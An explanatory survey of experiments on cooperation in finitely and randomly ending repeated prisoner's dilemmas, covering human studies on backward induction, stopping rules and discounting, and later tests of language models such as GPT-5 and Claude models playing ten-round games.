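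People cooperated most when they had a 50% chance of meeting the computer, and least in the single games. A 0.1% chance made no significant difference. By the end of the experiment, more than 60% of players in each of the three ten-round groups cooperated in round one, and fewer than 10% did in round ten. These results support the model's prediction that beliefs about the partner matter, but the games were too short to test the limit that Kreps and colleagues put on defection. With these payoffs, their formula guarantees that a player will imitate tit-for-tat only while more than about 23 rounds remain, even at a 50% chance.

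In the single games, some people kept cooperating through all 200 rounds, although the cooperation rate was below 30% in the last ten. Andreoni and Miller concluded that many people come to the experiment already inclined to cooperate, which they called "homemade altruism". A player who suspects that their partner is not purely selfish may therefore be right.

In the ordinary ten-round games, the average round of first defection rose with practice, from 1.5 in the first game to 5.5 in the last. This seemed to contradict Selten and Stoecker.

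### The value of trying cooperation

Embrey and colleagues reanalyzed the raw data from five earlier experiments, with 340 participants in all, to find out why such results conflicted. Average cooperation rose with practice in the ten-round games and fell in games of two or four rounds. In eight-round games, whether it rose or fell depended on the payoffs.

A longer game offers more to gain from cooperating, while a player who stops cooperating after the partner's first defection still risks being exploited only once. These incentives could also explain why people cooperate more in longer games, a pattern many researchers had attributed to the difficulty of reasoning back through so many rounds.

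Embrey and colleagues measured this trade-off by asking how confident a player must be in the partner for cooperation to be worth trying. They considered only two strategies, grim trigger and always defect. One of their games had eight rounds and paid 51 for mutual cooperation, 39 for mutual defection, 87 for defecting on a cooperator and 5 for cooperating with a defector.

| Player's strategy | Total if the partner plays grim trigger | Total if the partner always defects |
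|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 8 × 51 = 408 | 5 + 7 × 39 = 278 |
| Always defect | 87 + 7 × 39 = 360 | 8 × 39 = 312 |

Grim trigger earns 48 points more than always defecting if the partner also plays grim trigger, and 34 points less if the partner always defects. If p is the probability that the partner plays grim trigger, the two strategies earn the same on average when 48p = 34(1 − p), which gives p = 0.41. Always defecting earns more at any lower p, and economists call this range of beliefs, here of size 0.41, the basin of attraction of always defect. The larger the basin, the more likely the partner must be to play grim trigger before cooperating earns more on average.

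In general, the size is ℓ / (H − 1 + ℓ − g), where g is the extra payoff from defecting rather than cooperating against a cooperator, and ℓ is the loss from cooperating rather than defecting against a defector. Both are divided by the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The formula is a simplification, since a player facing grim trigger would do even better by cooperating until the last round and then defecting.

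With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the basin has a size of 0.20 in a four-round game and 0.06 in a ten-round game. The ten-round games common in tests of language models are therefore unusually favorable to cooperation when they use these payoffs, more so than Selten and Stoecker's game, where the basin has a size of 0.14.

In the earlier experiments, basin size helped predict who cooperated in round one. Once the analysis included basin size, the number of rounds had no significant effect of its own. But the longer games also tended to have smaller basins, so the two effects were hard to separate.

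### Varying the payoffs and the number of rounds

Embrey and colleagues therefore ran a new experiment with 212 students at New York University. Each student played 20 or 30 games of a known length, with a new random partner each time. Half of the conditions used the payoffs in the example above, which the researchers called difficult. The other half used easy payoffs, which were 63 for defecting on a cooperator and 22 for cooperating with a defector. The payoffs for mutual cooperation (51) and mutual defection (39) stayed the same. They chose the payoffs so that the difficult game with eight rounds and the easy game with four had basins of the same size.

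| Payoffs and rounds | Size of the basin | Cooperation in round one, games 1–15 → 16–30 | Cooperation in all rounds, games 1–15 → 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 | 1.00 | 29% → 20% | 15% → 9% |
| Difficult, 8 | 0.41 | 49% → 57% | 35% → 33% |
| Easy, 4 | 0.41 | 49% → 45% | 28% → 21% |
| Easy, 8 | 0.19 | 80% → 88% | 60% → 55% |

Embrey and colleagues found no significant difference in round-one cooperation between the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game. If longer games encouraged cooperation because backward induction is hard, the eight-round game should have produced more. With only three sessions of each game, the study could have missed a modest difference, and there was a gap of 57% to 45% in the later games. The payoffs clearly mattered, though, as the easy payoffs raised round-one cooperation in eight-round games by about 30 percentage points.

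Average cooperation also changed with practice. In the easy eight-round game, it rose from 48% the first time people played to 61% the eighth time, then fell to 52% by the thirtieth. An experimenter could therefore have concluded that people learn to cooperate, or the opposite, depending on whether they looked at only the first eight games or only the later ones.

### Learning when to stop

Players in this experiment increasingly used what Embrey and colleagues call threshold strategies. A player with a threshold of six cooperates through round five, or until either player defects if that happens sooner, and then defects for the rest of the game. A threshold of one is the same as always defecting, and a threshold beyond the last round is grim trigger.

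In the easy eight-round game, the share of play that fitted a threshold strategy rose from 57% the first time people played to 89% the last. It also rose in every earlier experiment where it could be calculated.

Two kinds of learning then move the average round of first defection in opposite directions. Beginners often defect early and then try to restore cooperation. As they settle on a threshold, they stop defecting early, which raises the average. But the best reply to a partner with a threshold of six is a threshold of five, so experienced players also learn to defect sooner, which lowers it.

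In the easy eight-round game the two effects canceled out, and the first defection came in round 5.3 on average in both halves of the experiment. But among pairs in which both players cooperated in round one, the first defection moved earlier. Excluding round one, the most common round for cooperation to break down moved earlier by about one round every ten games.

Most of the conflict between the older studies arises because Andreoni and Miller's average included players who had not yet learned to cooperate, while Selten and Stoecker's covered only games from the 13th onward in which cooperation was already established.

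To estimate what would happen after many more games, Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student's choices. Each simulated player starts with beliefs about which strategies other people use, mostly threshold strategies and tit-for-tat. After every game, the player gives more weight to the strategy that best matches the partner's moves. The player is more likely to choose strategies that would earn more against the strategies it expects others to use, but sometimes makes mistakes in choosing a strategy and in carrying it out.

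In simulations of 1,000 games, cooperation unraveled very slowly in the easy eight-round game. Round-one cooperation stayed above 80% for a long time but was still declining at the end, while round-five cooperation fell to 9%. In the other three games, overall cooperation soon dropped below 10%.

The payoffs explain most of this difference. When Embrey and colleagues gave the simulated players from the easy eight-round game the difficult payoffs, cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games. With the easy payoffs, a player who waits a round or two too long to defect loses little, and so has little reason to defect sooner. In the difficult game, defecting from the start earned the most throughout. Removing the most cooperative players only slightly sped up unraveling in the easy game.

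### Four hundred games with the same people

Thirty games may be too few to show where unraveling ends. For *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants played 20 ten-round games on each of 20 consecutive weekdays, with randomly changing, anonymous partners. Of the 113 who started, 94 finished, playing an average of 375 games each. Players earned 7 for defecting on a cooperator, 5 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection and 1 for cooperating with a defector.

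For the first week, the results resembled those of earlier studies. Cooperation rose in the early rounds and fell in rounds nine and ten, and players started defecting in earlier rounds as the week went on. From about the seventh day, the distribution of first-defection rounds no longer changed significantly from day to day. Overall cooperation stayed above 84% throughout the experiment.

Mao and colleagues attribute this to 36 of the 94 players, whom they call resilient cooperators. After the first week, each of them followed grim trigger in at least 80% of games, never defecting first in those games, although many of their partners defected on them near the end. From the second day onward, they earned less than the other players. In a survey afterward, 33 of the 36 said they had followed this policy deliberately.

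Other players began the same way but gave up. One of them wrote, "I was only being cheated over and over again in the final rounds", and described defecting in round ten, then in round nine and finally in round eight. Data from a single session would therefore have overestimated how many people were committed to cooperating.

A minority of resilient cooperators, who never defect first, can be too small to halt unraveling. Suppose they make up 40% of partners, and the rest all start defecting in round nine. A player who defects from round eight earns 48 points against either kind of partner. Waiting until round ten earns 52 against a resilient cooperator and 44 against the others, or 47.2 on average, so the player does better by defecting early.

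Suppose instead that the other partners start defecting in round seven. Defecting from round six earns 44 points. Waiting until round ten earns 52 with a resilient partner or 40 with one of the others, for an average of 44.8, so waiting is better. Each time defection moves one round earlier, the player gives up another round of cooperation with the resilient partners, while the advantage over the other partners stays the same.

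Mao and colleagues also simulated players who learn what their partners do and choose thresholds accordingly. With no resilient cooperators, defection spread back to round one within 400 games. When 40% of players were resilient cooperators, most of the others settled on thresholds of eight, nine or ten and stayed there for at least 4,000 games. In the simulations, at least about 10% of players had to be resilient cooperators to prevent complete unraveling.

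The experiment's length and small pools may have helped cooperation. Participants knew that the study would last for weeks, and each played within a pool of fewer than 60 people, so they could have guessed that they would meet the same partners again. Some said they cooperated because the study was long, while others mentioned fairness, guilt or their partner's earnings. Players also cooperated more in the final rounds of games at the start of each day than in those at the end of the day before, a pattern the simulations did not reproduce.

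### When a group can punish

A known end can also affect a group whose members can punish each other. Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton (2008) studied this in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment*, using a public-goods game with either 10 or 50 periods. In each period, each member of a three-person group received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared project. A contribution raised the group's total earnings but lowered the contributor's own. In some groups, members could then pay to reduce another member's earnings.

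Earlier experiments, mostly short, found that punishment increased contributions but cost more than it gained. Over 50 periods, however, punishment left groups and individuals better off. In a passage that Reason magazine quotes, Gächter, Renner and Sefton explain that the costs of punishment become negligible and the gains from cooperation outweigh them. A short game can therefore include the cost of establishing cooperation but end before most of the benefit arrives, so averages over 10 and 50 periods can differ even if people behave identically in the first 10.

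National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* reports that the good behavior did not last through the final stage, when people tried their luck or punished with impunity. Gächter argued that this ending does not reflect real interactions very well. Engelmann and Nikiforakis cite evolutionary models in which punishment is less likely to raise group earnings, even in the long run, if players have more ways to punish.

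### Which theory fits

Nearly 90% of experienced players cooperated in round one of the easy eight-round game, although full backward induction predicts defection from the start. Backward induction better describes how players learn. Players who expect a defection in round eight try to defect in round seven, and over many games this moves defection earlier, following the steps of the proof. They may not foresee that their partners will do the same. In a 2016 experiment by Kagel and McGee, which Embrey and colleagues summarize in their online appendix, teams discussed when to defect and tried to do so one round before their opponents, without considering that the opponents might be reasoning the same way.

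The reputation model correctly predicts early cooperation and defection in the last round. It assumes that players suspect some partners of being conditional cooperators, and Mao and colleagues found many such people. But Selten and Stoecker objected that the model predicts early cooperation and late defection from the first game, whereas people take several games to learn this pattern. In a 2015 experiment by Cox and colleagues, players who moved first saw how their partners had behaved in an earlier game. According to the model, this should have reduced cooperation by removing the uncertainty that makes reputation valuable, but these players cooperated more.

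Radner's idea that players tolerate small losses fits the slow unraveling of cooperation in the easy eight-round game, where waiting too long to defect reduced earnings only slightly. It explains the last round less well, because only 3% of players cooperated there in the later games, even though doing so would also have lost them little compared with a whole game's earnings. The idea fits better if players compare the loss with what they can still earn. Limited memory explains little, because the experimenters told players the length of the game and showed them the history.

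Researchers disagree about whether unraveling eventually reaches round one. In the simulations by Embrey and colleagues, cooperation was still falling after 1,000 games, and the most cooperative players made little difference. Mao and colleagues saw cooperation level off within days and credit those players with stopping the decline. Their game was also more favorable to cooperation, with a basin of 0.11 compared with 0.19 in the easy eight-round game. Mao and colleagues do not know how the share of resilient cooperators depends on the payoffs or the number of rounds. Neither team had people play hundreds of games with the difficult payoffs.

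## Random stopping and discounting

Random termination removes the known last round from which backward induction starts. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced this method in 1978, and it became the standard laboratory substitute for a game that never ends.

### Why the chance of another round works like a discount

If δ is the chance of another round, round two takes place with probability δ, round three with probability δ², and so on. A player who maximizes expected points should therefore multiply each round's payoff by the probability that the round takes place. With δ = 0.9, the 3 points from mutual cooperation in round ten are worth only about 1.2 at the start of the game, because the game may end before then. A player in an endless game who valued each round at 90% of the one before would use the same weights, as would a learning algorithm with a discount factor γ of 0.9.

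The expected length, L, follows from the same reasoning. The players are sure of one round, and with probability δ they then face the same game again, so L = 1 + δL, which gives L = 1/(1 − δ). That is 2 rounds at δ = 0.5, 4 at 0.75 and 10 at 0.9. The expected number of remaining rounds does not shrink as the game goes on, so at δ = 0.9 a player who has reached round 30 still expects ten rounds, counting the present one. Players face the same problem in every round, and backward induction cannot start because no round is known to be the last.

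Game lengths vary widely around this average. With δ = 0.9, one game in ten ends after a single round and just over half end by round seven, while about one in eight lasts more than 20 rounds.

### How likely the next round has to be

Suppose the partner plays grim trigger. A player who does the same earns 3 points in every round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects at once earns 5 points, and then 1 in each later round, because the partner never cooperates again. The expected total is 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating earns at least as much when

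3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 0.5. Defecting gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in every later round, so cooperating scores at least as well when the expected number of later rounds is at least one. Waiting to defect later doesn't help, since the comparison is the same in every round. When δ is at least 0.5, both players using grim trigger is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Below 0.5, no equilibrium has both players cooperating in every round, because no punishment is harsher than permanent defection.

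This calculation assumes that the player is sure of the partner's strategy. In a stricter test, the player must choose a strategy when the partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect. The table gives the expected totals at δ = 0.6.

| Player's strategy | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 7.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Always defect | 6.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

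The averages are equal at δ = 0.6. Above that, grim trigger has the higher average, and game theorists call cooperation risk-dominant. Between 0.5 and 0.6, two players who trust each other can sustain cooperation, but grim trigger is the better choice only for a player who thinks the partner is more than 50% likely to play it too.

The second threshold also depends on the payoff for cooperating with a defector, which is 0 here and does not affect the first threshold. If that payoff were −10, grim trigger could still sustain cooperation when δ is at least 0.5, but cooperation would be risk-dominant only when δ is at least about 0.87.

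The size of the basin of attraction of always defect has the same formula here as in a game of known length, with 1/(1 − δ) in place of H. At δ = 0.9 it is 0.06, the same as in a game known to last ten rounds, so by this measure cooperation is equally attractive to try in both games. But only a known ending lets a player plan to defect in just the last round.

### The folk theorem and its limit

The folk theorem, which game theorists knew in the 1950s before anyone had published it, extends this result beyond mutual cooperation. It covers any pair of average payoffs that the players could reach through some pattern of moves and that gives each of them more than the minimax payoff, which is 1 point here. If δ is close enough to 1, some subgame-perfect equilibrium yields those averages.

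Some of these equilibria are quite unfair. Suppose Ann cooperates in every round while Ben alternates between cooperating and defecting, and both switch to permanent defection if either departs from the pattern. Ben averages 4 points a round and Ann 1.5. With δ = 0.9, Ann still does better by keeping to the pattern. Even when defecting is most tempting, in a round when Ben cooperates, she expects 15.8 points from keeping to the pattern and 14 from defecting. Taking turns exploiting each other is also an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.25.

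Constant defection is an equilibrium at every δ, so the folk theorem allows for cooperation but does not predict it. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) quotes a 1993 remark by Fudenberg and Maskin, who proved a general version of the theorem, that the theory of repeated games "does not make sharp predictions". When δ is 0.9, for example, two agents that always defect are as much in equilibrium as two that play grim trigger.

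### Axelrod's two tournaments

In Axelrod's first computer tournament, each game lasted 200 rounds, and the entrants knew this when they wrote their programs. For the second tournament, Axelrod wanted to avoid endgame effects, so he let each game end at random, with a probability δ = 0.99654 of continuing after each round. That value gives a median length of 200 rounds and an average of 289.

The two tournaments provide poor evidence about the effect of endings because much else changed between them. Dal Bó and Fréchette count 14 participants in the first, all game theorists, and 62 entries in the second, some from readers of magazines for users of small computers. Entrants in the second had also seen the results of the first. In addition, a program that does well in a tournament need not behave as people do.

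### The same expected length with two endings

A higher δ makes a game longer as well as less predictable, so a rise in cooperation could come from the length alone. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) separated the two effects by comparing games that ended at random with games of the same expected length whose ending was known. The subjects were 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who played for money. In half of the sessions, one student rolled a four-sided die in front of everybody after each round to decide whether the game continued. In the other half, everybody knew the number of rounds in advance. Nobody played more than one game with the same partner.

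The table leaves out the first three games of each kind, in which the students were still learning.

| Expected rounds | Random ending | Cooperation in all rounds | Cooperation in round one | Known ending | Cooperation in all rounds | Cooperation in round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | δ = 0 | 9% | 9% | H = 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | δ = 0.5 | 27% | 31% | H = 2 | 10% | 13% |
| 4 | δ = 0.75 | 38% | 46% | H = 4 | 21% | 35% |

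The two halves of each row differ for longer games, so length was not the only thing that mattered. They match for single games, which suggests that the two groups of students were similar. Round one gives the fairest comparison, because both groups then expect the same number of future rounds. The gap widens after that, and in round four 35% cooperated when the game might continue, compared with 11% when they knew it was the last round.

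Dal Bó also chose two sets of payoffs so that grim trigger could sustain cooperation at a δ of 0.45 or higher with the first set and 0.54 or higher with the second. At δ = 0.5, both players cooperated in 19% of rounds with the first set and 3% with the second. The students responded to a small change in payoffs much as the theory predicts. But 19% is low, given that the theory allows mutual cooperation in every round. Cooperation was not risk-dominant with either set, which would have required a δ of at least 0.67.

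The students' earlier games also affected how often they cooperated. At δ = 0.5, they cooperated 38% of the time if they had just played games with δ = 0.75, but only 15% if they had just played single games. Researchers who repeat this experiment with language models have to decide whether to let one game influence the next.

### Fifteen experiments together

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the raw data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people, 157,170 choices and 32 combinations of δ and payoffs. They looked mainly at round one, because later choices depend on what the partner has done. The table shows how often people cooperated in round one, depending on whether δ reached each threshold.

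| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation is not an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperation is an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Cooperation is not risk-dominant | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Cooperation is risk-dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Practice widened both gaps, largely because people stopped cooperating in games where cooperation could not be sustained. Experience also explains why early studies found that δ mattered little. In Roth and Murnighan's original experiment, raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 increased round-one cooperation by only 17 percentage points, but each person played just one game at each δ. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate from the pooled data that the same change would raise cooperation by about 14 points in a first game, 39 in a seventh and 61 in a fifteenth. A test that gives each player a single game can therefore miss most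 of the effect.

Neither threshold guarantees cooperation. When cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as in single games. Even when it was risk-dominant, the rate varied widely. With δ = 0.875, 86% cooperated in round one of the seventh game when a player lost little by cooperating with a defector. When that loss was about ten times as large, only about a third did, although δ was still above both thresholds. Cooperation was high only when conditions favored it so strongly that even a player with serious doubts about the partner should try it. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, experienced people will probably cooperate little at δ = 0.55, and may not cooperate much more at 0.65.

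People seem to cooperate in these games mainly because they expect something in return. In their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette describe a 2012 experiment by Reuben and Suetens in which players could make their choice depend on whether the current round was the last. Players cooperated more when it was not, and few cooperated in the last round even when they knew their partner was cooperating. The survey also found that when cooperation was an equilibrium, it was not reliably linked to risk aversion or to generosity in other games.

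### Doubts, luck and bets on the ending

Selten and others objected in 1997 that a constant δ is not believable, because players know the session has to end. If they were certain that the experiment could not run past midnight, the last round before midnight would be a known last round, and backward induction could start there. Dal Bó and Fréchette reply that this argument requires players to rule out any later round completely, which somebody still playing at a minute to midnight would hardly do. They also find that cooperation doesn't collapse toward the end of these games or toward the end of the session.

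A milder version of the objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that players may combine the announced odds with their own guess about when the experimenter will stop, so their effective δ may differ from the official one. When Dal Bó asked people how long games would last, the average answers were 1.96 rounds at δ = 0.5 and 3.81 at δ = 0.75, close to the correct 2 and 4. But if the official δ is just above a threshold, the players' effective δ could easily be below it, so comparing several values of δ is safer than relying on one.

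Random game lengths create another difficulty, because people who have just played a long game are more likely to cooperate in the next one, even with a new partner. In the pooled data, a previous game of 15 rounds instead of 5 raised round-one cooperation by about six percentage points. Using the same data, Mengel, Orlandi and Weidenholzer (2021) showed in *Match length realization and cooperation in indefinitely repeated games* that the lengths of the first few games have a substantial effect on cooperation in later ones. Two groups with the same δ and the same payoffs can therefore behave differently because one happened to get longer early games. In a talk titled *History matters*, Mengel reported that this can alter the comparison between experimental conditions. Experimenters can reduce the problem by drawing the lengths in advance and using the same sequence in every condition.

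Some players also act on guesses about when the game will stop. In *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026), people played 24 games against a computer after being told that it would follow grim trigger, which removed any doubt about how their partner would play. In each round, they earned 75 points for mutual cooperation, 30 for mutual defection, and 120 for defecting while the computer cooperated. Defecting on a cooperating computer therefore gained 45 points at once but lost 45 in every later round, which again puts the threshold at δ = 0.5. The best plan was to cooperate in every round if δ was above the threshold and to defect in every round if it was below. Because the chance of another round stayed the same throughout a game, switching from cooperation to defection was never part of the best plan.

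In each of three groups, two of students and one of online workers, only 1–3% of people followed the best plan throughout. Many began by cooperating and then defected in a round that they apparently guessed would be the last. Duffy and colleagues call this end-timing and found that it became more common with experience. With δ = 0.7, defecting gains 45 points but loses an expected 105, whether in round one or round five. The players may have believed, as in the gambler's fallacy, that a game became more likely to stop the longer it lasted.

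Random stopping does not entirely prevent endgame defection, because a player can still defect near the point where they imagine the game will end (end-timing). When two people play each other, a defection after several rounds of cooperation could reflect either end-timing or lost confidence in the partner, and the defection looks the same in both cases. Researchers can distinguish the two by pairing the player with a scripted partner whose strategy the player knows.

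Players also made the opposite mistake of cooperating when they should have defected. At δ = 0.4, where defecting was best, more than half of the students and online workers in the main experiment cooperated in round one. Between 40% and 54% of each group cooperated at least once after defecting in the same game, which could gain them nothing because the computer always defected after a player's first defection. Counting only total cooperation would make these players look more cooperative, although part of their cooperation came from misunderstanding the game.

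### Other ways to stop a game

Unlike some other studies, Normann and Wallace (2012) found no difference in average cooperation between known and random endings. But Dal Bó and Fréchette consider this result uninformative because each participant played only one repeated game, and δ itself has little effect in a first game.

Random stopping has a practical drawback as well: it produces many short games. With δ = 0.75, a quarter of games end after one round and only 42% reach round four, so an experimenter sees little of how players respond to each other. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, devised a method called block random termination to deal with this. With blocks of four rounds, it works as follows:

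1. The experimenter announces δ and the length of a block.
2. The players play four rounds and see each other's moves, but do not learn whether the game has already ended.
3. After the fourth round, the experimenter reveals whether the game stopped during the block, and in which round.
4. If it stopped in round two, say, only rounds one and two count toward the players' earnings, and the game is over.
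5. If it did not stop, the players start another block of four.

A choice in round three matters only if the game reaches that round, which happens with probability δ², so the incentives are the same as with ordinary random stopping. But the experimenter observes at least four rounds of every game.

Fréchette and Yuksel compared this method with three others, all with δ = 0.75. The first was ordinary random stopping. The second guaranteed four rounds, with payoffs shrinking by a quarter each round, after which the game continued at random. The third began with the same four rounds but ended with a single choice between two options, whose payoffs matched what grim trigger and always defect would have earned from then on. The students played 12 games in which mutual cooperation was an equilibrium, then 6 in which its payoff was too low for it to be one.

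| Stopping rule | Round-one cooperation when it is an equilibrium | When it is not | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random stopping | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Block random termination | 61% | 18% | 43 |
| Shrinking payoffs, then random stopping | 53% | 25% | 27 |
| Shrinking payoffs, then a single choice | 68% | 18% | 50 |

All four methods give the right direction, but the last one does so for the wrong reason. Under that method, experienced players treated the final choice as a separate game. They were only 3 percentage points more likely to cooperate in round five when both players had cooperated in round one than when the partner had defected, compared with 62 points under the other three methods. Because the two stages were not linked, the first four rounds became a game with a known end, and cooperation fell steadily through them.

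Shrinking payoffs and random stopping give the same incentives to a player who maximizes expected points, but people behaved differently under them. An estimated 14% of players always defected under ordinary random stopping, compared with 26% when the game began with shrinking payoffs. Games that began with shrinking payoffs also lasted longer, averaging seven rounds instead of four, so greater length did not increase cooperation when the value of the future was held constant. The difference in behavior may be specific to this game, because *How Long is Forever in the Laboratory?* (2021) found similar behavior under three stopping rules, including block random termination, in an experiment on the use of money.

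The strategies people used under block random termination were closer to those under ordinary random stopping, although 25% always defected there too. Cooperation rose slightly at the start of each new block, as if players were starting afresh, but this rise disappeared with practice. Fréchette and Yuksel therefore recommend ordinary random stopping as the default and block random termination for experiments with many games per player.

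How an experimenter scores the game can undo all of these methods. Dal Bó and Fréchette advise against paying people for one round picked at random because this makes early rounds count too much. Round one is in every game, and in a short game it is likely to be picked. The same problem arises if an AI agent's goal is the highest average score per round instead of the highest total. With δ = 0.9, round two then counts for about 61% as much as round one, instead of the correct 90%. Under this scoring, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger could sustain cooperation only if δ were at least about 0.72, instead of 0.5.

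## Language models told which round is the last

Many researchers who test language models tell them how many rounds they will play, often ten. A widely copied prompt from *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) gives the rules, the history so far and the sentence "You will play 10 rounds in total with the same player". Affonso later used the same structure.

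In the prisoner's dilemma that Akata and colleagues used, a player earned 10 points for defecting on a cooperator, 8 for mutual cooperation, 5 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. OpenAI's GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, cooperated in all ten rounds with itself and with three other partners that never defected. In each of those games, defecting in round ten while its partner cooperated would have earned it 2 more points with no risk of retaliation. With a program that defected only in round one, GPT-4 cooperated in that round and defected in the other nine. Both patterns match grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until its partner defects and then always defects.

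### "At least 10 rounds" and "10 rounds"

Those games can't show whether the announcement affected GPT-4, because every prompt included it. Pal and colleagues varied the announcement in games between Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, using all 15 possible pairs, including each model with itself. Each pair played one game after being told that the interaction "lasts at least 10 rounds" and another after being told that it "lasts 10 rounds". The prompts were otherwise the same, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a full record of earlier moves.

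All five models cooperated in every round when the wording included "at least". Without those two words, four models still did, but GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth in each of its five games. The payoffs, the partners and the first nine rounds were identical under both wordings, so the missing words almost certainly caused GPT-5's last-round defections. The overall cooperation rate fell only from 100% to 98%, because GPT-5 defected six times among the 300 choices made by both players across all 15 games.

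GPT-5 earned 32 points against each of the other four models, the most possible against a partner that cooperates until someone defects. Against itself it earned 28, because both copies defected in round ten. Each would have earned 30 if both had cooperated to the end. A copy that foresaw the other's defection could also have earned 30 by defecting in round nine.

GPT-5 therefore took the first step of backward induction but showed no sign of taking the second. Stopping there may have been sensible, because cooperating in round nine raises the expected score if the partner is more than 50% likely to reward it in round ten, and four of GPT-5's five partners did cooperate in that round.

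Each pairing played only one game under each wording, at settings that make a model's answers nearly repeatable. More games with the same prompt would therefore probably have added little, but testing other wordings could have shown whether the result depends on the phrasing used.

### Answering without an explanation

Pal and colleagues asked the models for a single letter and added "Give no explanation." This may have affected the result, because language models often do better on problems with several steps if they can write out their working first. GPT-5 can reason in hidden text before it answers, and the researchers set it to high reasoning effort. They list no such setting for the other four models. GPT-5 was also the only model that defected in round ten, so the experiment cannot show whether the reasoning or some other difference between the models caused the defection.

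As a control, the researchers asked each model 50 times to play a single game, also without an explanation. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 defected every time, Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated 8 times, and Llama cooperated all 50 times. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o can evidently choose the dominant move without writing an explanation, but they did not treat round ten of ten as a single game.

The ban could still be the reason. In the single game, the prompt tells the model that no further interaction will follow. In the ten-round game, the model has to notice that the round number equals the total and work out what that implies, after seeing nine rounds of mutual cooperation. Llama's cooperation in round ten doesn't show how it handles a known ending, since it cooperates in the single game too.

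The models may also not have been trying to earn as much as possible. The prompt describes the final reward as the total number of points but contains no instruction to maximize it. In a separate experiment, Pal and colleagues described the game only as lasting several rounds and added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points." The table shows how often each model then cooperated in round one.

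| Model | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-4o | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

Three of the models that cooperated to the end of the ten-round game stopped cooperating immediately when told to maximize their points. This was a poor way to follow the instruction in a repeated game, but it shows how much their cooperation depended on what they thought the goal was. The researchers did not test this instruction with a known ending. Cooperation in round ten could therefore mean that a model failed to see the opportunity to gain by defecting, or saw no reason to take it.

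### Final rounds in 25 models

Affonso tested far more models and let them write before choosing. The 25 models came from seven developers and played ten cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The table shows how often nine of the models each cooperated in selected rounds, as a percentage of games.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
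| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 70.8 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 69.0 | 74.6 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 68.9 | 75.6 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 66.7 | 73.6 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 67.2 | 65.6 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 44.6 | 41.1 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 66.2 | 57.4 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
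| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.8 | 18.5 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 1.0 |

Affonso uses these curves to describe three "strategic personalities". Terminal cooperators, such as Claude Opus 4.6, cooperate in more than half of final rounds, and Affonso suggests that they value cooperation for its own sake. Strategic exploiters, such as Gemini 3 Pro, cooperate in more than half of ninth rounds but in fewer than 10% of tenth rounds. Unconditional defectors, such as GPT-5 Nano, cooperate less than 20% of the time in every round.

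Several models fit none of these descriptions. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost stopped cooperating in round ten, but they had cooperated too little in round nine to count as strategic exploiters. Affonso's abstract reports 57% cooperation in the final round for Anthropic's frontier models, which is about right for three of the four. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4.5, fell from 61% to 32%, while its successor, Sonnet 4.6, did not fall. Since neighboring versions can differ this much, these figures are a poor guide to models released after Affonso's study in the spring of 2026.

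GPT-4.1 has no separate reasoning mode, yet it nearly always defected in the last round when it could write before choosing. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, always cooperated in the last round when Pal and colleagues asked for a single letter. The models, prompts and partners all differed, so the comparison only suggests that writing before choosing affects cooperation. Running the same model with and without the ban on explanations would test this directly.

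### What the 57% is made of

In Affonso's study, the frontier models played against fixed programs rather than each other. Each model played one game against each program in each type of game, and the prisoner's dilemma had 13 programs. One program always cooperates and one always defects. Others start by defecting, choose at random or do the opposite of the model's last move. The final-round figure of 57% is an average over all these programs.

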